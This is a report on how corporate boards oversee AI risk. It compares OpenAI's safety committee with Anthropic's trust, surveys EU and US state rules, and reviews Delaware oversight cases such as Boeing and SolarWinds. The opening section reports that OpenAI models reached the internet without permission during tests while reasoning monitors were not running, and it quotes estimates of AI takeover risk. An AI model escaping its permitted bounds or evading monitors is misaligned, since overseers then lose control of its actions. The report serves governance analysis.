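A committee that only reviewed finished models would have had nothing to review. The terms of OpenAI's committee also cover development and let it require safeguards, so it probably had the formal authority to order the tests to stop in June or July. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes.

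An escalation rule like the consumer lender's could have helped here. If staff had been required to tell the committee's chair within one working day whenever a model reached the internet without permission, Kolter would have heard about the problem well before July, provided staff had recognized it. The rule would not have helped with events that nobody understood, so the committee would also have needed better monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on these tests.

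The scope of the committee's power also matters for research. In September Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. By November, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of AI companies' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now". It is unclear whether the committee could order OpenAI to stop this work. Improving an algorithm is part of developing a model, but it may happen years before any release, and the September 2024 document that apparently defines the committee's powers is not public.

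### The critics' findings and OpenAI's response

The coalition's September 2026 report, written by lawyers from Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reviews 20 commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general. It rates five as met, eight as presumably met, and four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The remaining three, rated "potentially noncompliant", concern whether directors put the mission first on safety, whether the company gives the Foundation enough staff and money, and whether most of the company's directors are independent.

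The authors are not neutral. Their coalition opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, and OpenAI served one of them, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena at his home during the Musk lawsuit. But their ratings are fairly restrained, and the authors give OpenAI credit for the delays that Kolter described.

The coalition's complaint about staff is probably its most important. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A bank's risk committee can ask a chief risk officer to check what managers tell it. If Kolter's committee has nobody like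 that, it depends for information on the teams whose models it may have to stop.

The critics also found OpenAI's main safety policy out of date. The Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, did not mention the new structure or the committee's power to stop a release. It also set no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous category, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then classed its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities without having updated the framework. A committee can overrule a weak policy, but its job is harder if managers write the rules for a model after building it.

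OpenAI does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but it had already addressed some of these problems. On August 18 it promised new safeguards and an updated policy, and said it would slow training in the meantime. It also said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Critics might still object that the committee may be partly responsible for the failure under investigation.

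Besides Kolter, the terms require a second Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board, and the coalition also complained that OpenAI had not named one. The OpenAI Foundation then announced that Christiano would join its board and the committee, and would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. That seems to meet the requirement, about seven weeks before the October deadline. The Foundation described its governance as "stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano plainly fits that description, since he said in his statement that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable.

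Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Even with him on the committee, most of its members probably sit on both boards. Those members have to put the mission first on one board and, on most subjects, balance it against shareholders' returns on the other.

As of September 11, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The same article says the committee makes the final decision on releases, including that of Astra the week before. The committee therefore presumably allowed Astra's release, but the public does not know what conditions, if any, it set.

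### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's safeguard works at an earlier stage, by changing who chooses the directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, this number will grow to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the government.

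| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Directors of the nonprofit that controls the company | Trustees with no financial stake in the company |
| Power over a release | Can stop it | None directly |
| Power over the company's directors | None of its own, but the Foundation's board appoints them | Elects and removes some, and eventually most |
| Shareholders' check | Two-thirds can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year | A large enough supermajority can change the trust's powers |

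Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a committee of the company's board and can't block a model's release. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release, and told the board and the trust before going ahead. If the trustees thought a model due out in a few days was dangerous, they could object, but their formal remedy would be to replace directors and hope that the new board overruled the chief executive, which could easily take longer than the time left before release.

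The trust does have one advantage over OpenAI's committee, because the directors it elects vote on everything, including the budget for safety research and the choice of chief executive. The committee has authority only over "safety and security", and OpenAI has not explained publicly what that covers. A trust that chose its directors well might rarely need a power to stop releases, because the board would hire managers who stopped them first. But outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether this was happening.

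A developer could also combine the two safeguards by letting outside trustees elect its directors and giving some of those directors the power to stop a release. The accord may move Anthropic partway toward this arrangement. The company had no designated risk committee when Stelling and colleagues studied its policies in 2025, but it now has to name a committee of the board, and the trust can't fill that role.

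OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, but the accord calls for a committee of "its board", which might mean the company's. The attorneys general required the company to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but the coalition could not confirm that it exists. It is sensible to count the Safety and Security Committee, because it has more power than the accord calls for.

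### Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

The other four signatories disclose much less. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety policies of 12 developers, including these four (for SpaceX, they graded the policy of xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026), and none of the four described board-level oversight of risk. Alphabet's risk and compliance committee or Meta's privacy and product compliance committee could receive the reports that the accord describes. But neither company has said publicly that its committee can stop a model, and there is no sign that any committee at Nvidia or SpaceX can.

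At three of these companies, the founders' voting power would limit what an independent committee could do. Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, Musk controls SpaceX's, and Alphabet's two founders together hold just over half of its votes. If a committee blocked an important release, the founders could decline to reelect its members, even if the committee met every formal test of independence. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors, so a founder can't do this alone.

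IPO filings could eventually reveal more, because a company that lists its shares has to tell investors about its directors and main risks. In September 2026 Reuters reported on a leaked Anthropic prospectus in which, according to Basu, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The coverage dealt with the company's prospects and costs rather than its board committees. OpenAI has postponed its own offering until it can, in Altman's words, "make confident safety decisions".

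A listing would also put pressure on the safeguards, because new shareholders would be paying for growth. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power to appoint directors and the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after an offering. Investors should also know before buying shares which decisions require directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests.

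### What the EU code and the state laws require

The EU's Code of Practice is clearer about boards than any of the three state laws, because it calls for a board committee or another suitable independent body to oversee the most serious risks. OpenAI's committee would seem to qualify, and a body like Anthropic's trust might if it had the job of overseeing those risks. The code also calls for developers to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, which the coalition doubts OpenAI's committee has. But it does not require that overseers have the power to stop a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

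California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it. Each company chooses those practices, so it could comply without a board committee. But it must give employees who work on the gravest risks an anonymous way to report dangers. At least once a quarter, it must also share their reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.

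That partly closes the gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints procedure, which covers only accounting and auditing. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone build a biological weapon now has a legal route to the directors, but one who thinks a chatbot is harming teenagers may not. The law mainly covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

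New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither law appears to require an independent board committee, so a developer in Illinois could have to pay for an annual audit without having to decide which directors will review it.

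These laws can also discourage a company from promising much. OpenAI can face penalties in California if it breaks its published framework. In May 2026 it issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, and the coalition found it weaker than the older Preparedness Framework. Unlike the newer document, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities in certain fields. Likewise, a developer that wrote its safety committee's power to stop a release into its California framework could face penalties for ignoring that power, while a rival that left it out would not.

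## What courts require of directors, and what part committees play

A state can fine a developer that breaks its published safety framework, but the company pays the fine. Directors risk their own money mainly through shareholder lawsuits claiming they failed to oversee the company. Delaware judges have developed the rules for these claims case by case since 1996. The leading cases involve ice cream, cancer drugs, car parts and aircraft, so a board has to apply them to AI by analogy. They still help a board choose a committee, because in each one a judge examined which directors were supposed to watch the risk, what they heard and what they did next.

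### Good faith and the two kinds of claim

Caremark International, a health care company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and paid out about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, and the two sides agreed to settle. In *In re Caremark Intern. Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), the judge, Allen, had to decide only whether the settlement was fair, and he approved it largely because he thought the claim was weak. He also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them, and that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable.

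The directors paid nothing under that settlement. It mainly required a new compliance and ethics committee of four directors, two of them from outside management, that would meet at least four times a year. Allen considered this a modest benefit.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit against the directors because the staff's failure did not prove that the directors had failed too. The directors had approved compliance policies and received periodic reports, and their audit and community responsibility committee had reviewed the compliance program every quarter.

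Since then, shareholders have had two ways to bring an oversight claim. In a reporting-system claim, they allege that directors made no good-faith effort to set up board-level reporting on a risk. The consumer lender's shareholders would bring this claim if its board had never arranged to hear about its credit model. In a red-flags claim, shareholders allege that directors had a reporting system but consciously ignored its warnings. They would bring this one if the lender's risk committee had read for four months that the error rate was 8% and done nothing.

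Both require bad faith, which means the directors must have known they were not doing their job. Gross negligence is not enough, even though Delaware courts define it as conduct close to recklessness. A director who reads the lender's error report carelessly and misses the 8% has probably not acted in bad faith.

*Stone v. Ritter* also placed the oversight duty under the duty of loyalty, which limits the protection directors get from their company's charter (its founding document, not the committee charters discussed so far). Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporate statute lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies' charters include such a clause. It defeats a suit over the carelessly read report but does not protect directors against a valid oversight claim. Delaware law also generally stops a company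 from reimbursing directors for what they pay the company to settle an oversight suit, so insurers usually fund the settlements.

### What shareholders have to show

An oversight claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone. Shareholders who want to sue without asking the board first have to show that asking would be futile, usually because at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Most oversight suits fail at this step, on a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the shareholders' detailed allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to bad faith. Most suits that survive the motion settle before anyone testifies.

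The allegations come largely from the company's own records. Section 220 of the statute lets shareholders inspect these records before suing, and a 2025 amendment generally limits inspection to formal documents such as minutes and the materials directors received. If the minutes never mention a risk, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it. If a committee spends an hour questioning managers about a chatbot but records only that "management gave an update", it has little proof that it did its job.

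Judges also separate legal risk from business risk. Directors may decide how much business risk to take, even unwisely, but they may not decide to break the law. Slights (2019), in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, explained that shareholders therefore find it harder to bring a claim over business risk than over a failure to monitor compliance with laws and regulations. He added that directors must be more rigorous in overseeing "mission critical" operations governed by outside regulations. Operations are mission critical when they are so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor their risks.

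### An ice cream maker with no system at all

The idea of mission-critical risk comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. The company recalled all its products, temporarily closed its plants and had to accept an expensive rescue investment.

Managers had received reports of listeria in the plants for several years. The minutes did not show that managers had passed these reports on to the board, although they had told it about some favorable inspection results. According to the complaint, the board had "no committee overseeing food safety" (quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). It also had no process for the full board to discuss food safety and no rule about what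 managers had to report.

The lower court had dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside inspections and managers who briefed the board on operations, so the judge thought the shareholders were really complaining that its controls had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Managers received food safety information through Blue Bell's systems, but the complaint supported an inference that the directors had made no effort to create a system for getting that information to the board. Complying with food regulations was no substitute for such a system, because a regulator's inspection of a plant does not inform the board.

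The lack of a food safety committee was only one of several facts behind the ruling. A committee would not have helped Blue Bell's directors if it never met, but regular discussion of food safety by the full board probably would have. The parties settled the suit in 2020 for $60 million, with no finding that any director was liable.

### Three companies that had committees

Unlike Blue Bell, Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts based in China, had a committee responsible for the risk at issue. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), that risk was unreliable accounts, which the law required the audit committee to oversee. The company disclosed in 2014 that its financial controls had serious weaknesses, particularly over transactions with people connected to its managers. Three years later it said it would have to restate accounts going back to 2014.

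The minutes showed that Kandi's audit committee sometimes went many months between meetings and met for less than an hour, which was too little time for the subjects on its agenda. The company had agreed that it had produced all the relevant records that existed, so Vice Chancellor Travis Laster inferred that the committee had held no other meetings, and he refused to dismiss the suit. Kandi had an audit committee, an internal audit department and an outside auditor, but the complaint suggested that the committee met only when securities law required it to and then accepted whatever managers told it. Laster was ruling on allegations, and no court found Kandi's directors liable.

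Kandi is the most relevant of these cases for boards that assign AI oversight to the audit committee. A very busy committee might have eight minutes a quarter for AI, which would not by itself be bad faith. But a committee that knew its AI controls were broken and still gave them eight minutes would be in a much weaker position.

Clovis Oncology had a suitable committee and an attentive board. The company had no products on sale and depended on one promising lung cancer drug, Roci. Its nominating and governance committee was responsible for compliance with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. According to Slights, the full board was "hyper-focused" on Roci and spent hours discussing it. Several directors had run drug or medical companies, and one was a Harvard cancer researcher who had led clinical trials.

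The trial's rules counted a patient whose tumor shrank as a success only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage. Clovis also counted unconfirmed cases. In June 2014, managers told the board that the success rate was 58% and would improve as patients had their second and third scans, so some patients had not yet had them. A later slide labeled Roci's figure "Unconfirmed". The company kept telling investors that the rate was about 60% and raised hundreds of millions of dollars. In November 2015 it admitted that the confirmed rate was as low as 28% to 34%, and its shares fell by 70%, a loss of more than $1 billion in value.

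The committee and the regular reports showed that Clovis had a reporting system. But the reports also strengthened the red-flags claim by showing what the directors knew, and Slights let that claim proceed. The directors' expertise did not help them, since people who had spent careers in drug development would have struggled to argue that they did not know what "unconfirmed" meant. A technology committee of AI specialists could face the same problem if it saw a model's test results and let the company publish more favorable ones than it had seen.

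Clovis settled a separate investor suit for $142 million, and the company and two executives paid penalties to the SEC. No court found its directors liable on the oversight claim.

In *Teamsters v. Chou* (2020), different people had raised warnings over several years. A subsidiary of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen opened sterile vials of cancer drugs, pooled the contents and put them into syringes. This let it sell the small surplus that manufacturers include in each vial, but exposed the drugs to contamination. The subsidiary called itself a pharmacy and so avoided registering with the FDA. AmerisourceBergen eventually paid $260 million in a criminal case and $625 million in a civil one.

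In 2007 a law firm told the board's audit committee about gaps in how the company supervised compliance in the division that included this subsidiary. An executive who had raised concerns about the syringe business later lost his job and sued, and prosecutors then subpoenaed documents. The directors signed annual reports that mentioned the suit and the subpoena. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock found no sign in the minutes that they had followed up on the law firm's report or discussed the executive's allegations, and he let the claim proceed.

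The directors eventually prevailed. The board gave a special committee of independent directors the power to investigate the claims. The committee decided that pursuing the claims was not in the company's interest, and the court allowed it to end the case in 2023.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing went through two motions to dismiss before the same judge, one successful and one unsuccessful, and completely reorganized its board's safety oversight between them. The two rulings are the closest thing in this field to a before-and-after comparison.

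Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed both a reporting-system claim and a red-flags claim against the directors to proceed. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but focused on financial risk, and the full board set aside no regular time for safety. Engineers could raise concerns with a review body of managers, but it had no link to the board.

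Zurn gave little weight to the arguments that Boeing's managers sometimes mentioned safety and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified every aircraft, much as the Supreme Court had treated similar arguments in the Blue Bell case. Managers chose when to mention safety, and usually did so in connection with production or the company's reputation. She treated the first crash as a red flag in itself, because the complaint suggested that directors had responded to it mainly as a public relations problem. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, placed the ruling in a series of product-safety cases in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable.

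The parties settled that November for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, calls this one of the largest settlements ever in a suit brought on a company's behalf. The settlement also required Boeing to have an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, which it had first set up in 2019, and a safety organization reporting to both that committee and the chief engineer. At least three directors had to know about aviation, engineering or product safety, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board.

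| | Around the first crash, 2018 | Around the door plug accident, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, with the audit committee covering legal compliance |
| Safety at full board meetings | No regular time | Discussed at every meeting |
| Rule for telling directors about serious incidents | None | Within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable |
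| Directors' first meeting or call about the accident | An optional call more than three weeks later | A committee meeting within a day |

*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes Boeing's new system. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks. It received a register of safety and quality risks that included measurements and the progress of repairs. Separate reports covered recent incidents, their causes, and a program for employees to raise concerns. The audit committee received an annual report on the main compliance risks. The chief aerospace safety officer briefed the full board twice a year.

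### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

The plane's body had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing's workers had to open the door plug by removing four bolts. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. The workers replaced the rivets but did not put the bolts back or record that they had removed them. No inspector checked the door plug after they closed it.

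The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 planes a month and, in a special audit, found 97 alleged breaches of its rules at Boeing and Spirit. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement that had let it avoid prosecution over the earlier crashes. If the reforms were meant to ensure that the factory followed its own procedures, they had not done so by then.

Boeing shareholders sued again, arguing that a company that misbehaves, reforms and then fails again should face stiffer liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026). They could no longer say that the board had no reporting system, so they argued that it had ignored what the system reported. The complaint listed, across 95 pages, what directors had read about inexperienced workers, defective parts from Spirit, debris left inside planes, retaliation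 against inspectors and poor records.

Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026, sitting in the lower court to finish it after she had joined the Delaware Supreme Court. She wrote that the shareholders risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty", and she agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A warning counts as a red flag only if it alerts directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.

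She found that the reports fell short of this for different reasons. Some concerned business risks, such as the difficulty of hiring skilled workers after the pandemic. Others described real safety problems, such as debris in planes, that had not contributed to the accident. A red flag has to warn of something similar to what later went wrong, so a report about lost tools does not prove that directors ignored a warning about missing bolts.

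The shareholders also argued that the board had knowingly approved production targets that the factory could not meet safely. They compared Boeing with Massey Energy, a coal company whose directors faced claims in 2011 that they had let its chief executive flout mine safety laws for profit. Zurn saw little resemblance, because the shareholders did not claim that Boeing's targets were illegal, and their examples showed the company delaying production increases when defects or regulators required it.

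### The hardest part of the Boeing ruling

The most difficult evidence for the directors was about production records. Boeing's workers stamp each manufacturing step to certify that they have done it properly. Directors learned from reports in 2022 and 2023 that improper stamping was a continuing compliance problem. The 2023 report described the problem as "steady" since 2021 and noted that the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Proper stamping was a legal requirement as well as a business matter, and a related failure, the missing record of the bolts' removal, contributed to the accident.

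Zurn answered that managers had told the directors about the stamping problem and their response to it. The managers had investigated the causes, introduced mandatory training and simplified the instructions. On the missing removal records, the directors had seen only that the FAA had opened investigations and taken formal action. The complaint did not show that the directors knew the FAA's investigations and action concerned removals.

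The claim requires bad faith. A board that reads for two years that a repair is not working should arguably demand a different one, but failing to do so is a failure of judgment, not bad faith. The boards of Boeing and Clovis both received documents that revealed a problem. At Boeing, the documents also described managers trying to fix it, whereas at Clovis, managers kept publishing the wrong figure and the directors did not stop them.

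A 2024 ruling on the pharmacy chain Walgreens followed similar reasoning. The chain's computer system defaulted to five insulin pens per box, which led to a whistleblower suit and a $209.2 million settlement with the government. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, the suit came up at several meetings, the review included a report from the chief compliance officer, and the company reprogrammed the system in April 2018. The court dismissed the oversight claim because the board had made a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a reporting system.

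If every candid report could become evidence against directors, they would be safer asking for fewer reports. Zurn's ruling removes that incentive, but it may encourage managers to send a committee hundreds of pages mainly so that the company can produce them later. Boeing's directors received many reports but did not learn from them about the removal records, which was one of the things they most needed to know.

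Lawyers broadly agree on what the ruling says, but many of those commenting on it defend companies. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend clear committee mandates, routes for escalation, and records of what directors investigated and how they followed up. Their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented Boeing. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) gives much the same advice. Yim, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, go further, as their title suggests. The older cases still stand, though, and the ruling would not help a board as uninformed as Blue Bell's, because Boeing's board received so much information.

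Other litigation over the accident was still pending at the time of the dismissal. A federal court in Virginia was hearing a securities suit over Boeing's public statements, and related claims that its directors had misled shareholders about safety oversight had survived a motion to dismiss. Zurn treated these as a separate question, because directors can oversee safety in good faith and still describe that oversight misleadingly. A company that tells investors its audit committee reviews AI every quarter should therefore make sure the committee does so.

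### What this means for the choice of committee

The courts in these cases did not favor one committee over another. Blue Bell's directors could have used a food safety committee or the full board. The AmSouth directors relied on an audit committee, and the Clovis directors had a nominating and governance committee. Boeing's second board divided the work between a safety committee and an audit committee while the full board discussed safety at every meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court said in the Blue Bell case that directors have "great discretion to design context- and industry-specific approaches", and later judges have quoted that phrase repeatedly.

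For each mission-critical risk, the law requires some group of directors to receive reports on a schedule that doesn't depend on managers choosing to raise the subject. When a report shows that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, those directors must respond in good faith, but their response doesn't have to succeed. An audit, risk, technology or safety committee could meet this standard for AI, and so could the full board.

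Naming a committee can still help directors in court. Its charter shows that the board meant to watch the risk, its calendar shows how often it did, and its minutes show what it asked. But shareholders can use the same records against the directors. If a charter calls for quarterly AI reviews and the minutes record only one in two years, shareholders have stronger evidence than if the board had made no commitment.

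The choice also affects which directors may be liable, because judges assess liability one director at a time. Suppose a board of 12 assigns AI oversight to a committee of four, and the committee ignores a clear warning and never passes it on to the full board. Shareholders might show that those four directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, but they would have to show this for six directors to sue without first asking the board to act. If the same warning had gone to the full board, all 12 might face that likelihood and the suit could go ahead.

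Keeping bad news in a small committee would be risky if the company's survival depended on AI, because the other eight directors could face a reporting-system claim for never arranging to hear from the committee. It would also defeat the purpose of having a board. The rule that protects both the company and its directors is the one Boeing adopted for serious accidents, under which the committee or the full board hears about them within about a day.

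Executives can face these claims too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility, so an executive in charge of AI who hides a serious legal problem from the board could be sued for it. The second Boeing suit named 13 officers, but Zurn found that the directors could judge the matter impartially, so the decision whether Boeing should sue its own managers belonged to them.

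A board could meet all these requirements and still choose a structure that works badly. The judge in an oversight case asks whether directors tried to oversee the risk, and never has to decide whether a different committee would have found the problem.

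## Whether the oversight duty covers cyber and AI risk

The cases about ice cream, cancer drugs and aircraft all involved safety laws. Few laws say how strong a company's passwords must be or how often its credit model may be wrong, so a judge may treat a hack or a faulty model as a business risk that turned out badly. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) noted in May that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI, and no such ruling seems to have followed by early December. For now, Delaware's rulings on cyberattacks are the closest guide.

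### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors make business decisions carefully and in good faith, and they decline to second-guess them. The rule allows the consumer lender's directors to accept that its credit model will wrongly approve 5% of loans, even if this turns out to be a terrible decision. For much the same reason, the Court of Chancery in 2009 rejected an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages.

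Directors have no such freedom to break the law. A Delaware company may pursue only lawful business by lawful means. If the lender's directors knew that the model illegally refused Black applicants, they could not keep using it even if it earned more than the likely fine.

Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2024), in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*, applied this line to red-flags claims. She wrote that the directors must have ignored breaches of the law "so obvious and material" that ignoring them showed bad faith, and that ignoring a business risk is not enough. She also described a more extreme kind of oversight claim, in which directors deliberately have the company break the law for profit.

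### Marriott's slow repair

Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016. Hackers had been in Starwood's reservation system since 2014, but Marriott did not find signs of them until September 2018. The breach exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests.

Marriott's board ranked cybersecurity as the company's top risk for 2016 but ordered no specific check of Starwood's security before the purchase. Afterwards, the board and its audit committee heard about cybersecurity regularly. In February 2017 the chief information officer told the directors that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standards. The full board did not get another update on the repairs to Starwood's security for a year.

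In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, Will (2021) dismissed the shareholders' suit and found no sign that Marriott's directors knew of any lawbreaking. The card standards were contract terms imposed by banks and card companies, not laws. Managers had also told the board that they were fixing the problems, and although the work was probably too slow, that did not amount to bad faith. She added that Marriott "was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator".

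A British regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million for violating data protection law. The fine did not save the shareholders' claim, because they made no detailed allegations that the directors knew of the violation. But Vice Chancellor Will warned boards that as cyber law develops, "corporate governance must evolve to address" the risks.

### Two committees and 26 months at SolarWinds

SolarWinds' directors had much less evidence of oversight than Marriott's, who could cite regular reports. Russian hackers hid malicious code in software updates that up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers received, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value.

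Two board committees shared oversight of cybersecurity. The nominating and governance committee covered it as part of corporate risk, and the audit committee's charter required members to discuss it with managers.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | SolarWinds lists its shares |
| February 2019 | Managers brief the nominating and governance committee on cybersecurity |
| April 2019 | That committee adds cybersecurity to its charter |
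| November 2019 | An outsider tells IT staff about the password "solarwinds123", in use since 2017 |
| January 2020 | A possible follow-up discussion by the nominating and governance committee does not take place |
| December 2020 | SolarWinds discovers the attack |

During those 26 months, neither committee reported to the full board on cybersecurity, and the full board never discussed it. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock called the committees' conduct "far from ideal" but dismissed the claim.

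Glasscock gave three main reasons. First, SolarWinds had not broken any law, because the securities regulator's guidance concerned disclosure and the stock exchange's cybersecurity guide was not binding. Second, the company had a reporting system, though a poor one, because the board had assigned cybersecurity to two genuine committees and one of them had held a briefing. Third, the directors had not ignored any red flags, because nobody had told them about the password and the briefing did not warn of an imminent attack. Glasscock thought that a prudent director would have asked why no reports were coming, but that failing to ask was careless and did not amount to bad faith.

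Glasscock also left two questions open. He could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for failing in bad faith to monitor a business risk, though no Delaware court had yet imposed liability on that basis alone. He doubted whether a crime by outsiders was connected closely enough to the board for directors to be liable. Justice Karen Valihura (2023) affirmed the dismissal for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*.

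This is a low standard, and a board should not copy SolarWinds. The ruling protected directors from paying damages but did not help the customers whose systems the hackers entered.

### When a regulator has already intervened

TransUnion, a credit bureau, could not claim that no law applied, because it had agreed to a binding order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in January 2017. The agency had found TransUnion's advertising and billing misleading. TransUnion paid a $3 million penalty, set aside $13.9 million for customers and promised to change its practices.

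TransUnion sent the regulator a plan for the remaining changes. Its lawyers advised that it could wait for the regulator to respond before carrying out the plan, but the regulator never did. In May 2019 the regulator warned that TransUnion might be violating the order. One complaint was that a heading was in 19.63-point type instead of 24-point.

Will dismissed the suit against the directors, writing that "imperfect compliance is not bad faith". The audit and compliance committee had reviewed the plan before the company sent it, and managers had kept it informed about the regulator's letters and the company's response. The directors could rely on the lawyers' advice even if it was wrong, and TransUnion was still contesting the regulator's reading of the order in court.

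Regions Bank's directors fared worse. The bank had to pay $191 million for charging overdraft fees that the same regulator considered unlawful, and a shareholder alleged that the board had failed to act on clear warnings. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the Court of Chancery declined to dismiss the case that September. Unlike TransUnion's directors, who had overseen an effort to comply, the Regions directors had allegedly allowed the fees to continue.

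Shareholders have also brought oversight claims over privacy. In July 2025, Meta's shareholders took an $8 billion claim to trial, alleging that the company had violated a Federal Trade Commission privacy order. It was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to reach trial in Delaware, according to an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day.

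### Whether AI is mission-critical or an ordinary business risk

The law firm Fenwick thinks courts may extend the oversight duty to AI at companies where AI is core to the business. That would clearly include a frontier developer, and probably a lender whose model decides every application. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that scattered oversight by operating staff is not enough, and that boards have to consider AI risk across the whole company. Bongiorno and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell why a model behaved as it did, which complicates monitoring. That would not excuse a board from asking for reports, since the board can track how often a model is wrong without knowing why.

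The opposing argument is that most decisions about AI are ordinary business decisions. Directors choose how much to spend, how accurate a model should be and when to launch it, and some of these choices will fail. If directors had to pay for the failures, they might refuse risks that shareholders want them to take.

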